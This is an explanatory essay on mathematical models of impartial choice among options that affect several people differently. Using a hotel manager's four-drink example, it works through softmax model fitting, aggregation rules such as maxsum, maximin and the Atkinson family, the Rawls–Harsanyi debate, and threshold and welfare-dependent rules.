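# Models of what people think should be done when one choice affects several people differently

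## The problem and how a choice model is fitted

Many decisions produce a single outcome that several people share, and those people seldom all want the same thing. Examples include choosing a class's field trip, a family's dinner or a city's policy. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have tried to describe with formulas what an outsider with nothing to gain would choose for such a group. Their models take numbers for how much each person values each option and predict the outsider's choice.

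A hotel manager with two guests makes a case small enough to work by hand. The manager can put out only one drink for both guests, A and B, who value the four drinks on hand as follows:

| | Drink 1 | Drink 2 | Drink 3 | Drink 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guest A | 3 | 5 | 4 | 12 |
| Guest B | 4 | 8 | 11 | 2 |

The numbers come from *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once* by Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), who built the table so that each drink is best by a different standard.

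Each drink is an *option*, an action the decider can take that gives everyone affected something at once. A and B are the *recipients*. The numbers are *utilities*, and the models treat a 5 for A as exactly as good as a 5 for B. This assumption matters because if A had used a scale with numbers twice as large, drink 4 would have the largest total instead of drink 3. An *aggregation rule* is a formula that turns the recipients' utilities into one score per option. *Maxsum* adds them up (7, 13, 15 and 14, so drink 3 wins), while *maximin* uses the utility of whoever is worse off as the score (3, 5, 4 and 2, so drink 2 wins). The manager, who drinks nothing, is a *third-party decider*, a person or system that chooses for others and neither gains nor loses by the choice.

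### Neighbouring problems

Most mathematical work on fairness deals with dividing goods, where B cannot have an item that goes to A. But when a group chooses one drink for everyone, B's enjoyment of it takes nothing from A. In *Markets for Public Decision-making* (2018), a person's utility depends on their own bundle when people divide goods, and on the group's single decision when they share an outcome.

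Some ideas about fairness in dividing goods don't apply when everyone shares the same outcome. One is envy, a standard test that checks whether anyone would rather have another person's share. *Fair Public Decision Making* (Conitzer, Freeman and Shah, 2016) gives the example of a couple choosing a restaurant, where Alice likes Italian food and Bob likes Indian. If Alice swapped places with Bob, she would still be eating the same food. Proportionality does still apply. It requires that each of *n* people get at least 1/*n* of the utility they would have if they made every decision alone. For the drinks, that means at least 6 for A (half of 12) and at least 5.5 for B (half of 11), and no drink provides both. Conitzer and colleagues point out that a series of decisions allows more compromise, since Bob may accept Italian food if he gets to choose the film afterwards.

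Formally, making a shared choice is a more general problem than dividing goods. *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* (2026) explains how to turn any division problem into a shared choice by listing every way of handing out the goods and treating each complete allocation as one option. With *n* people and *m* indivisible goods there are *n*<sup>*m*</sup> options, so dividing three pastries between two guests becomes a choice among eight. Gates and colleagues suspect that people nevertheless reason differently about the two problems, and that experiments in which participants divide fruit may understate how much people care about the worse-off recipient of a shared item.

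Games in which the decider has a stake are less relevant here. In a dictator game, one player chooses between payoffs for herself and a passive partner. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) fitted a choice model to many such decisions and found that most people put reliably positive weight on a stranger's payoff but weighted their own roughly nine times more. Because self-interest affects these choices so strongly, they are a poor way to learn how someone would balance A against B. But the fitting methods are much the same, so the methods literature on these games is also useful for third-party choices.

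The wording of the question also matters, because a person can judge one society fairer but prefer to live in another. In *Trade-Offs in Fairness and Preference Judgments*, Ordoñez and Mellers (1993) showed Berkeley undergraduates pairs of invented societies, each drawn as a scatterplot of salary against work. The students judged which society was fairer and which they would prefer to live in. One experiment, with 70 students, varied how closely salary followed work. The strength of that link was the best predictor of fairness rankings for 74 per cent of the students, but of preference rankings for only 50 per cent. For most of the others, the best predictor of preference was the minimum salary.

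Asking what should be done is different from asking which society someone would choose to live in or what is fair. Somebody choosing a society has an imagined salary at stake, which the hotel manager does not, and somebody asked what is fair may ignore the total benefit. Gates and colleagues avoided the word "fair" because it tends to make people think of equality and need. How well that works is less clear, since their participants were asked "Which drink would you like to serve?" and many still explained their answers with words like "fair" and "balanced".

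### From scores to parameters

Fitting begins with an aggregation rule, which gives every option a score. The scores then have to become probabilities, because people are not perfectly consistent. If a model predicted drink 2 with certainty, a single participant who picked drink 3 would refute it. The usual bridge is the *softmax choice rule*, under which the probability of choosing option *j* is

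$$P(j) = \frac{e^{\beta S_j}}{\sum_k e^{\beta S_k}}$$

where *S<sub>j</sub>* is the option's score, the sum in the denominator runs over all the options, and *β* is the *precision* parameter. Some authors call *β* the inverse temperature, and others, Stanley and colleagues among them, divide by a temperature instead of multiplying by a precision. Under maximin the four drinks come out like this:

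| Precision | Drink 1 | Drink 2 | Drink 3 | Drink 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

At precision 0, the chooser ignores the scores and picks at random. As precision rises, the probability of choosing drink 2 approaches 1. Only differences between scores affect the choice, so a fee for the manager that is the same whichever drink she serves would cancel out of the formula. The size of *β* is meaningful only relative to the units of utility. If every utility were written out of 100 instead of 10, the *β* that fits the same choices would be one tenth as large.

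Response times provide some independent evidence that such probabilities track how hard a choice is. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) fitted a softmax model to the choices of 1,727 American respondents on the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Respondents took longer over the dilemmas for which the model gave probabilities close to one half, even though their response times had not been used to fit the model.

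The next step is to calculate the *likelihood*, which is the probability, under the model, of all the choices people made. If the choices are independent, it is the product of their individual probabilities. Suppose three people see the drinks table, and two pick drink 2 and one picks drink 3. Under maximin with precision 1, the likelihood is 0.64 × 0.64 × 0.24, or about 0.098. It is 0.016 with precision 0 and 0.088 with precision 2. The likelihood is highest, at 0.107, when precision is about 1.35, so that is the maximum-likelihood estimate.

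Maxsum can be fitted to the same three choices. Its best-fitting precision is about 0.22, which gives the choices a joint probability of 0.023. Maximin makes them more than four times as probable, but three people are too few to support much of a conclusion. Models that mix rules are fitted the same way, except that the score is a weighted sum of the scores under each rule and the search covers the weights as well as the precision.

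Real datasets contain hundreds of choices, so the product becomes too small for a computer to store, and researchers add up the logarithms of the probabilities instead. An optimiser then searches for the parameter values that give the highest total. It can stop at a local maximum, so *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, a methods guide for psychologists and neuroscientists, recommends restarting it many times from random points. When there are only two options, the procedure reduces to logistic regression, which *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) used to fit its models to Moral Machine data.

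Extra parameters almost always improve a model's fit to the choices used to estimate them, so a good fit to those choices is weak evidence for the model. The methods guide gives the extreme case of a model with one parameter per choice, set to whatever the person chose, which fits perfectly but can't predict new choices. Researchers therefore test models on *held-out* choices, which were not used in fitting. Gates and colleagues estimated weights from half of their participants on half of their tables, then predicted the choices of the other participants on the other tables. In their basic condition, they predicted 72.9 per cent of choices correctly, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four drinks.

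Held-out accuracy counts only whether people chose the option the model rated most probable, so a model that gave its top option, drink 2, a probability of 0.3 scores the same as one that gave it 0.9. It also doesn't show how much a better model could have predicted. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* addresses this second limitation by training a flexible machine learning model alongside the simple psychological ones. If the flexible model predicts new choices much better, the simple formula is missing something that people do systematically.

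Leaving out the precision parameter can also distort the fitted weights. Gates and colleagues required the weights on their four rules to be non-negative and to sum to one, rescaled each rule's scores so that the best option in a table scored 1, and had no separate *β*. In the drinks table, this gives drink 2 a probability of only about 0.33 when maximin carries all the weight, even if every participant picked it. When people choose more consistently than the model can represent, the fitted weights tend to go to an extreme, because that is the only way left to sharpen the predictions. This probably helps to explain why maximin often got a weight of exactly 1 when Gates and colleagues fitted a single set of weights to everybody. Such a result is good evidence that maximin matches the choices best, but weak evidence that people ignored the total.

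### One model for everybody, or one each

Suppose half of the participants always serve drink 2 and the other half always serve drink 3. A single model fitted to everyone will describe an indecisive person who cares somewhat about the worse-off guest and somewhat about the total, even though no participant chose that way. Fitting a separate model to each participant avoids this, but twenty choices are not many for estimating several weights, so some of the apparent differences between participants will be noise.

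Fitting everyone's choices together and averaging separate fits for each person can give different results on the same data. In one condition, Gates and colleagues told 33 participants that they would be one of the two guests, but not which one. A single fit to the pooled choices divided the weight almost evenly between maximin (0.52) and maxsum (0.48). Averaging the separate fits favored maximin and *maximax*, the rule of making the happiest guest as happy as possible. Gates and colleagues suggest that a few participants followed maximax very consistently. Those participants count fully in the average but have little effect on the pooled fit.

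A *hierarchical* model estimates the group and its members together. Kim and colleagues assume that each person's weights come from a normal distribution around the group's,

$$w_i \sim \text{Normal}(w^g, \Sigma^g)$$

where *w<sub>i</sub>* holds the weights of person *i*, *w<sup>g</sup>* the group averages, and Σ<sup>g</sup> describes how much people differ and which weights tend to go together. Somebody with few or erratic answers gets an estimate close to the group average, and somebody with many consistent ones gets an estimate of their own. What the model learns about one weight also helps with related ones: in a culture that puts a high value on saving infants, it will expect a high value on saving pregnant women.

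To test this, Kim and colleagues fitted the models to the first eight answers from respondents who had each judged 13 dilemmas, then predicted the last five. They varied the number of respondents from 4 to 128. The models with one set of weights for everybody improved with more respondents. The model that treated each person in isolation did not, because it didn't use one person's answers to predict another's. The hierarchical model kept improving, and it predicted better than the alternatives. That makes it the natural choice when each person answers only a few questions, as is normal in this field. However, it assumes that people's weights form a bell curve around a group average, which would describe neither camp if the sample were split in two.

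### Rules that agree too often

Careful fitting cannot distinguish between rules if the options do not separate them. In the drinks table, maxsum picks drink 3. The *product rule*, which multiplies the two utilities (giving 12, 40, 44 and 24 for drinks 1 to 4), also picks drink 3, so everyone who serves it adds to the evidence for both rules. Only the less popular choices distinguish the rules, because maxsum ranks drink 4 second and the product rule ranks drink 2 second.

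Overlap of this kind is common. Across the tables that Gates and colleagues used, options that scored well on maximin also tended to score well on *inequality aversion*, the preference for small differences between recipients, and options that scored well on maxsum tended to score well on maximax. If a participant serves a drink worth (5, 5) instead of one worth (4, 8), we can't tell from that choice whether they care about the worse-off guest or about the gap between the guests.

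The obvious remedy is to hold one rule's score constant, and Gates and colleagues included some tables of that sort. With two recipients, however, this makes other rules indistinguishable, so an experiment needs a mixture of tables. If every drink has the same total, maxsum rates them all equally, but any drink that is better for the worse-off guest also narrows the gap, so maximin and inequality aversion rank the drinks identically. If the worse-off guest's utility is held constant instead, maxsum and maximax rank them identically. Stanley and colleagues raise a similar objection to dictator games in which two players split a fixed sum, because generosity and a dislike of inequality produce identical behaviour in them. They instead drew payoffs at random from 1 to 5 for both players and both options, which gives 625 possible games, and compared 526 candidate formulas on the results.

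Before running a study, researchers can check whether their tables will let them estimate a model's parameters and tell rules apart. The methods guide recommends simulating choices from a model with known parameters, fitting the model to those choices, and checking whether the estimates match the known values. Researchers can test whole rules in the same way, by simulating a maximin chooser, fitting every candidate rule, and counting how often maximin fits best. If inequality aversion fits best in a third of these simulations, a narrow lead for either rule among real participants is very weak evidence. The comparison also ranks only the formulas included in it, so the best-fitting rule may still be a poor account of what people do.

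## Rules for combining several people's utilities

The simplest aggregation rules have nothing to adjust. If an option gives utilities $u_1, \dots, u_n$ to its *n* recipients, they score it like this:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maxsum:}\quad & \textstyle\sum_i u_i \\
\text{maximin:}\quad & \textstyle\min_i u_i \\
\text{maximax:}\quad & \textstyle\max_i u_i \\
\text{product rule:}\quad & \textstyle\prod_i u_i \\
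\text{pure inequality aversion:}\quad & \textstyle-\sum_{i<j} \lvert u_i - u_j \rvert
\end{aligned}
$$

On the hotel manager's four drinks, with A's utility first and B's second, they give these scores (the winner in bold):

| | Drink 1 (3, 4) | Drink 2 (5, 8) | Drink 3 (4, 11) | Drink 4 (12, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxsum | 7 | 13 | **15** | 14 |
| Maximin | 3 | **5** | 4 | 2 |
| Maximax | 4 | 8 | 11 | **12** |
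| Product rule | 12 | 40 | **44** | 24 |
| Pure inequality aversion | **−1** | −3 | −7 | −10 |

Maxsum depends only on the total, so a drink worth (0, 15) would tie with drink 3. Maximin depends only on the lowest utility, so a drink worth (5, 5) would tie with drink 2, even though B would get three points less and A would get no more. The usual way to break such ties is to compare the second-lowest utility, then the third, and so on. *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2021) calls this procedure leximax. Maximax depends only on the highest utility, so drink 4 would still win if B valued it at 0. The product rule uses everyone's utility, and for a given total the product is largest when the shares are equal. Drink 4 has a total of 14 and a product of 24, whereas (7, 7) has the same total and a product of 49.

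Pure inequality aversion selects drink 1, which is worse than drink 2 for both guests. It would also rank a drink worth (0, 0) above all four drinks. Most writers on welfare accept the *Pareto principle*, that an option better for everyone is better, and a rule based only on gaps violates it. People also seldom seem to want to reduce inequality by making others worse off. Charness and Rabin found in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* that only a minority of their participants would lower someone else's payoff to reduce inequality, even when it cost them nothing. A model of good choices should therefore include inequality aversion only alongside other considerations, if at all.

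### Mixtures with the total

*Quasi-maximin* mixes the total with the lowest utility:

$$S = (1-\lambda)\sum_i u_i + \lambda \min_i u_i$$

The name comes from *Social preferences*, where Charness and Rabin use it for people who make sacrifices to raise everybody's payoff, especially the lowest. At λ = 0 the rule is maxsum and at λ = 1 it is maximin. Drink 2 scores 13(1 − λ) + 5λ, or 13 − 8λ. Drink 3 scores 15(1 − λ) + 4λ, or 15 − 11λ. The two are equal when 3λ = 2, so the choice switches from drink 3 to drink 2 at λ = 2/3. Drinks 1 and 4 never have the highest score.

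If *x* is the lower of two guests' utilities and *y* is the higher, the formula reduces to *x* + (1 − λ)*y*, so a point for the better-off guest counts 1 − λ times as much as a point for the other. Moving from drink 3 to drink 2 raises the lower utility by 1 and cuts the higher one by 3, so the formula favors the move when 1 − λ is less than 1/3, which means λ is greater than 2/3.

The value of λ depends on whether the formula uses the total or the mean. With the mean, the switch comes at 1/2, although the underlying preference is the same. Chen and Hooker object to such mixtures because nobody can say what a given λ means in practice or why it should be, say, 0.4. This problem is serious for a planner who has to choose λ, but less serious for a researcher who estimates it from choices and reports which convention was used.

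The other common mixture subtracts the gaps between people. It descends from a formula that Fehr and Schmidt proposed in 1999 for players with money at stake, which Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, set out as

$$U_i = x_i - \alpha_i\,\text{behind}_i - \beta_i\,\text{ahead}_i$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the player's own money. The term behind<sub>*i*</sub> is the average amount by which the other players have more than she does, counting zero for anyone who doesn't, and ahead<sub>*i*</sub> is the average amount by which they have less, counted the same way. The weight α<sub>i</sub> measures how much she dislikes being behind, and β<sub>i</sub> how much she dislikes being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that being ahead bothers people no more than being behind (β<sub>i</sub> ≤ α<sub>i</sub>). They also kept β<sub>i</sub> between 0 and 1,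 since a player with a β<sub>i</sub> of 1 or more who was ahead of everyone would be willing to throw away money to reduce her lead.

A third-party decider has no payoff of her own and is neither ahead nor behind. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, therefore put the total in place of the player's money and treat all gaps alike. For recipients (or groups) of equal size, the score is

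$$S = (1-\alpha)\sum_i u_i - \frac{\alpha}{\binom{n}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\lvert u_i - u_j\rvert$$

where the second term is α times the average gap between two recipients. On the drinks table, drink 3 scores 15 − 22α, drink 2 scores 13 − 16α and drink 1 scores 7 − 8α. The choice moves from drink 3 to drink 2 at α = 1/3, and from drink 2 to drink 1 at α = 3/4.

With two recipients, this rule is equivalent to quasi-maximin when α is below 1/2. The gap between two people equals their total minus twice the lower utility. Substituting that into the formula gives *x* + (1 − 2α)*y*, which is quasi-maximin with λ = 2α. The switch from drink 3 to drink 2 at λ = 2/3 is therefore the same as the switch at α = 1/3, and no experiment with two recipients can distinguish the two rules in this range. Above α = 1/2, the better-off guest's utility has a negative weight, so the rule can favour an option that is worse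 for one guest and better for nobody. At α = 3/4, that weight is −1/2, which is enough for drink 1 to beat drink 2.

With three recipients, the two rules can rank options differently. The utilities (4, 5, 12) and (4, 8, 9) both have a total of 21 and a minimum of 4, so quasi-maximin rates them equally whatever λ is. The gaps add up to 16 in the first and 10 in the second, so the second scores higher under the other rule for any positive α.

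The manager also risks counting inequality twice. If A and B each have Fehr and Schmidt's preferences, the sum of their utilities is already their total payoff minus a multiple of the gap between their payoffs. If she subtracts the gap again, she penalises inequality once because the guests dislike it and once because she does. Ratings of drinks probably don't include the guests' feelings about each other's drinks, but ratings of a pay policy might include such feelings about each other's pay.

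*Mean minus variance* resembles the gap rule but penalises large differences disproportionately:

$$S = \bar{u} - \frac{k}{n}\sum_i (u_i - \bar{u})^2$$

The means of the four drinks are 3.5, 6.5, 7.5 and 7, and the variances are 0.25, 2.25, 12.25 and 25. Drink 2 overtakes drink 3 at *k* = 0.1, and drink 1 overtakes drink 2 at *k* = 1.5. These values of *k* depend on the units of utility. If all the utilities were ten times larger, the variances would be a hundred times larger, and the switches would happen at *k* = 0.01 and *k* = 0.15.

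This rule can break the Pareto principle at any positive *k*. With two recipients, an extra point for the better-off one lowers the score once the gap between them exceeds about 1/*k*. At *k* = 0.1, drink 4 scores 4.5, but it would score 4.475 if its value to A rose from 12 to 13. Economists often use a relative measure instead, such as the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. This removes the dependence on units, but used alone it still selects drink 1.

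### The Atkinson family

The mixtures combine two separate scores. The Atkinson family instead bends each person's utility before adding:

$$
S_\varepsilon =
\begin{cases}
\dfrac{1}{1-\varepsilon}\displaystyle\sum_i u_i^{\,1-\varepsilon} & \varepsilon \ge 0,\ \varepsilon \neq 1 \\[2ex]
\displaystyle\sum_i \log u_i & \varepsilon = 1
\end{cases}
$$

Engineers who allocate network capacity call this family of rules alpha fairness. At ε = 0, the score is the sum of the utilities. At ε = 1, it is the sum of their logarithms, which ranks options in the same order as their product. As ε grows, the lowest utility dominates the sum, and the ranking approaches that of maximin.

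The rule needs the divisor 1 − ε when ε is above 1. At ε = 2 the sum is 1/*u*<sub>A</sub> + 1/*u*<sub>B</sub>, which gets smaller as people do better. For the four drinks it is 0.583, 0.325, 0.341 and 0.583. Dividing by −1 makes these negative, and the highest is then −0.325, so drink 2 wins. Without the divisor, maximising the sum would produce a tie between drinks 1 and 4, the two worst. Moore and colleagues print the family without the divisor, so anyone who programs their equation for values of ε above 1 needs to add it.

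Drinks 2 and 3 have equal scores where

$$5^{1-\varepsilon} + 8^{1-\varepsilon} = 4^{1-\varepsilon} + 11^{1-\varepsilon}$$

This has no simple solution, but a numerical search gives ε ≈ 1.48. Drink 3 wins below that value, including under maxsum and the product rule, and drink 2 wins above it. Drink 1 never wins, because the score always rises when anyone's utility rises. Every rule in the family therefore respects the Pareto principle, which is an advantage over subtracting gaps.

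Chen and Hooker interpret the parameter ε as an exchange rate. If person *j* is better off than person *i*, a small gain for *i* makes up for a loss to *j* that is (*u<sub>j</sub>*/*u<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>ε</sup> times as large. At drink 3, where B has 11 and A has 4, the rate is 1 under maxsum, 2.75 under the product rule and about 7.6 at ε = 2. This rate rises with the gap between the two people, whereas the rate in quasi-maximin stays the same.

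They also raise an objection to ε values of 1 and above. Under the product rule (ε = 1), (6, 6) is exactly as good as (0.36, 100) or (0.036, 1,000), and there is no limit to how unequal the equally good options can become. Rules with ε below 1, the less egalitarian half of the family, avoid this only by letting someone fall all the way to zero. At ε = 0.5, for example, (0, 24) is as good as (6, 6). Under the product rule, an option that leaves everyone above zero is always better than one that leaves anyone at zero. At ε = 2, no gain to B could make up for a fall in A's utility from 6 to 3.

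Formulas that rank options identically can still make different predictions once they go into the softmax rule, where the differences between scores matter. The products for drinks 3 and 2 differ by 4, so with precision 1 the model makes drink 3 about 55 times as likely as drink 2. The logarithms of those products differ by only 0.095, which makes it 1.1 times as likely. One solution is the *power mean*, which Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, uses to put the whole family on one scale. It gives the equal utility that would be just as good as the actual distribution:

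| | Drink 1 | Drink 2 | Drink 3 | Drink 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0 (mean) | 3.50 | 6.50 | **7.50** | 7.00 |
| ε = 1 (product rule) | 3.46 | 6.32 | **6.63** | 4.90 |
| ε = 2 | 3.43 | **6.15** | 5.87 | 3.43 |
| ε → ∞ (maximin) | 3.00 | **5.00** | 4.00 | 2.00 |

At ε = 1, for example, drink 3 is as good as a drink that both guests value at 6.63. These scores are in the same units as the original utilities, so a given precision means roughly the same thing at every ε.

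Negative values of ε reward inequality, so writers on welfare exclude them, but somebody fitting a model to people's choices may want to allow them. When ε is below about −0.51, drink 4 ranks first, and as ε falls towards minus infinity the ranking approaches maximax. Allowing negative values therefore lets a single parameter cover four of the five simple rules.

### What the numbers have to mean

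These rules all treat the utilities as measurements, but of different kinds. Two changes to the table show the differences. The first adds the same constant to everyone's utilities. The second triples A's utilities and leaves B's unchanged, as if A had used a wider scale, so the drinks become (9, 4), (15, 8), (12, 11) and (36, 2).

| Rule | Original choice | Same constant added for everyone | A's utilities tripled |
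|---|---|---|---|
| Maxsum | Drink 3 | No effect | Drink 4 |
| Maximin | Drink 2 | No effect | Drink 3 |
| Maximax | Drink 4 | No effect | Drink 4 |
| Pure inequality aversion | Drink 1 | No effect | Drink 3 |
| Quasi-maximin, λ = 0.8 | Drink 2 | No effect | Drink 3 |
| Total minus gaps, α = 0.5 | Drink 2 | No effect | Drink 3 |
| Mean minus variance, *k* = 0.5 | Drink 2 | No effect | Drink 3 |
| Product rule | Drink 3 | Can change the choice | Drink 3 |
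| Atkinson, ε = 2 | Drink 2 | Can change the choice | Drink 3 |

Maxsum depends on comparing gains. A point for A must be as big as a point for B, but it doesn't matter who is better off. Adding 10 to each of A's utilities would raise every total by 10 and leave maxsum's choice unchanged. Maximin depends on comparing levels, so the same addition would change its choice to drink 3, because B would be the worse-off guest whichever drink the manager served. However, maximin uses only the order of the utilities. Squaring all eight original utilities would leave its choice at drink 2 but change maxsum's to drink 4.

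The product rule doesn't need a common unit. Tripling A's numbers triples every product, so the order stays the same, which is useful when two people may have used their rating scales differently. But the rule does need a meaningful zero. John Nash, who derived it in 1950 as a solution to two-person bargaining, set zero at what each person would get if the talks broke down. The score is therefore the product of *u<sub>i</sub>* − *d<sub>i</sub>*, where *d<sub>i</sub>* is that fallback. Chen and Hooker point out that an unfair fallback can lead to an unfair result. They also object to the axiom behind Nash's proof that stretching or shifting one person's scale must make no difference. This axiom rules out comparisons between people, and fairness is hard to judge without them.

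It isn't obvious what zero means when people rate drinks, since it might be the worst drink imaginable or no drink at all. Negative utilities are a bigger problem because the product of two negative numbers is positive, so an option worth (−3, −4) has the same product as drink 1. Moore and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping every utility in their scenarios at 1 or more.

### Rawls against Harsanyi

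The best-known argument about maximin and maxsum was between the philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi. Both started from a thought experiment in which you choose from behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing which of the affected people you will turn out to be. You can't favour yourself, so your choice should be impartial. Rawls concluded that you would choose by maximin, and Harsanyi that you would choose by maxsum.

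Harsanyi argued that being impartial means treating yourself as equally likely to be anyone, and that a rational person facing known chances maximises expected utility. If you might be A or B with equal probability, the four drinks have expected utilities of 3.5, 6.5, 7.5 and 7. You would choose drink 3, which is also the maxsum choice because each expected utility is half the drink's total. Harsanyi added that maximin is a terrible guide to risk in ordinary life, since someone who always guarded against the worst outcome could never cross a street.

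Rawls replied that the veil also hides the probabilities, so you can't assume you have an even chance of being A. When your whole life is at stake and you can't draw again, you should secure the best worst case. You must also be able to live with the result. As Chen and Hooker put the argument, a person can rationally accept ending up at the bottom only if she would have been even worse off under any other arrangement. Taken literally, this fails for the drinks, because A gets 5 from drink 2 but would have got 12 from drink 4. The argument has to be about the lowest position, whoever is in it. Any other drink would have left somebody with less than 5.

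Cousins turns the thought experiment into a game in which one player designs a world and an opponent decides whom the designer will be in it. An opponent who is free to choose will always pick the worst-off person, so the designer's best strategy is maximin. If the opponent has to choose at random with equal chances, the best strategy is maxsum. If you think there is a probability ρ that the opponent is free to choose, and that otherwise a fair coin decides, your expected utility is (1 − ρ) times the mean plus ρ times the minimum. This is quasi-maximin again, and drink 2 is the better choice if ρ is more than 1/2. On this view, Rawls and Harsanyi disagree about how pessimistic to be, and Robert Nozick's criticism that Rawls was too averse to risk means that Rawls set ρ too high.

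A person behind the veil might also reject drink 3 while being much less cautious than maximin requires. If ε in the Atkinson family stands for her aversion to risk, a value of 1.48 would be enough. Harsanyi replied that utilities in decision theory come from people's choices between gambles, so a utility of 10 is by definition as good as an even chance of 5 or 15. Such utilities already include people's caution, and adjusting them for it again would count it twice. This is correct for utilities measured through gambles, but a rating of how much a guest likes a drink isn't measured that way, so there may still be a lot of caution to add.

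I think the better objection to Harsanyi, which Rawls also made, is that gambling with my own prospects isn't much like imposing a loss on one person for another's benefit. If I accept an even chance of 4 or 11, I take the risk of getting 4 for the chance of getting 11. But once the manager has served drink 3, A has a 4, and B's 11 doesn't compensate her.

The better objection to Rawls is about cost. Chen and Hooker consider a health budget in which maximin equalises everybody's welfare, however expensive one patient is to help. Suppose there are 109 units of money and ten patients. Nine of them gain one point of utility per unit, and the tenth, who has an incurable disease, gains a hundredth of a point per unit. Maximin spends 100 units on the tenth patient and one on each of the others, so everybody has a utility of 1. Without the tenth patient, the other nine could have had about 12 each.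 If a law then limits spending on any one patient to 50 units, the tenth patient reaches only 0.5, and maximin provides no reason to give the others more than that, so half the budget could go unspent. Leximax would spend the leftover money, but without the limit it would still spend most of the budget on the tenth patient.

Rawls meant maximin for designing a society's basic institutions and distributing primary goods, which are those that any rational person would want. This protects the principle from objections based on cases like hospital budgets, but it also means his argument gives very little support to maximin as a rule for choosing a drink or a field trip. Harsanyi's argument does cover small choices, but only with utilities that few experiments measure.

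### Rules whose trade-off changes with circumstances

The expensive patient suggests a compromise in which the worst-off person has priority until it costs too much. Hooker and Williams (2011), in *Combining Equity and Utilitarianism in a Mathematical Programming Model*, express it with a threshold Δ:

$$
S =
\begin{cases}
2\min(u_1, u_2) + \Delta & \text{if } \lvert u_1 - u_2 \rvert \le \Delta \\
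u_1 + u_2 & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

The rule applies maximin when the two people's utilities are within Δ of each other and maxsum when they are further apart. Doubling the lower utility and adding Δ prevents a jump in the score at the boundary. Raising Δ from 4 to 6 raises drink 2's score from 14 to 16, while drink 3 stays at 15 because its gap of 7 is still over the threshold. The preferred drink therefore switches from drink 3 to drink 2 at Δ = 5.

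Hooker and Williams prefer Δ to a weight like λ because Δ is in the same units as utility. In health care, Δ might be a number of years in good health. A committee could look at what several values of Δ imply for typical cases, choose one and apply it consistently. That seems easier than agreeing on a value for λ, such as 0.6.

Oddly, the rule drops the worse-off person's priority when the gap is wide. With Δ at 5, an extra point for the worse-off guest counts double at drink 2, where the gap is 3, but counts no more than a point for the other guest at drink 4, where the gap is 10. Under the Atkinson family, this priority grows with the gap. Hooker and Williams have in mind cases where a wide gap means that the worse-off person is very hard to help, so it makes sense to stop trying at some point. But the rule drops the priority just as quickly when the gap has some other cause.

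With more than two people the formula becomes

$$S = (n-1)\Delta + \sum_i \max(u_i - \Delta,\ u_{\min})$$

and another weakness appears. Chen and Hooker (2021), in *Combining Leximax Fairness and Efficiency in a Mathematical Programming Model*, observe that among the people within Δ of the bottom, only the very lowest utility affects the score. With Δ = 3, the options (0, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 3) both score 6. The rule can even penalise a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one: (0, 2, 5) scores 8, and moving a point from the third person to the second gives (0, 3, 4), which scores 7. Their own version uses leximax in place of maximin to deal with the first problem.

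A threshold rule can also start with maxsum and switch to maximin when inequality becomes too great. One such rule counts each person's utility only up to Δ above the lowest. It leads to drink 2 when Δ is below 5 and drink 3 when Δ is above 5. Hooker and Williams's rule also switches at 5, but in the opposite direction, so a Δ of 6 leads to drink 2 under their rule and drink 3 under this one. It is therefore hard to tell how egalitarian a rule is from its threshold alone.

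The choice of rule might also depend on how well off everyone is. Hospitals normally treat the sickest patients first, but many disaster guidelines tell them to save as many lives as possible, which can mean passing over the sickest. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026) try to capture this in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* with a rule that is close to maxsum when total welfare is low and moves towards maximin as it rises.

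Choosing the rule by the level of welfare can be circular, because the level of welfare also depends on the rule. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and two patients, whose chances of survival without it are 0.1 and 0.5. The ventilator would double either patient's chance. The hospital maximizes the average chance of survival in a crisis, defined as welfare below 0.4, and otherwise uses maximin, which maximizes the lowest chance. If it maximizes the average, it gives the ventilator to the stronger patient, and the chances become 0.1 and 1. Welfare is then the average, 0.55, so there is no crisis and the hospital should have used maximin. If it uses maximin, it gives the ventilator to the weaker patient, and the chances become 0.2 and 0.5. Welfare is then the lowest chance, 0.2, so there is a crisis and the hospital should have maximized the average.

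Echenique and colleagues solve this by requiring the two to agree. In the simplest version of their model, with utilities between 0 and 1, the welfare *v* of an option is the number that satisfies

$$v = (1-v)\,\bar{u} + v\,u_{\min} \qquad\text{so that}\qquad v = \frac{\bar{u}}{1 + \bar{u} - u_{\min}}$$

This is quasi-maximin with the mean in place of the total, and with *v* itself as the weight on the worst-off person. Suppose that only drinks 2 and 3 are available, and that their utilities are divided by 11 so that the highest is 1. Drink 2 has a welfare of 0.520 and drink 3 has 0.517, so drink 2 wins. If both guests became ill and enjoyed everything half as much, drink 2 would fall to 0.277 and drink 3 to 0.294, so drink 3, which has the larger total, would win.

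The same formula applies to a whole hospital. If untreated patients have the same chances of survival as in the ventilator example, and there are ventilators for half of them, the vulnerable patients get priority as long as they make up less than 18.75 per cent of the total. Above that share, the stronger patients get priority. With ventilators for only 30 per cent, the threshold drops to 16.25 per cent.

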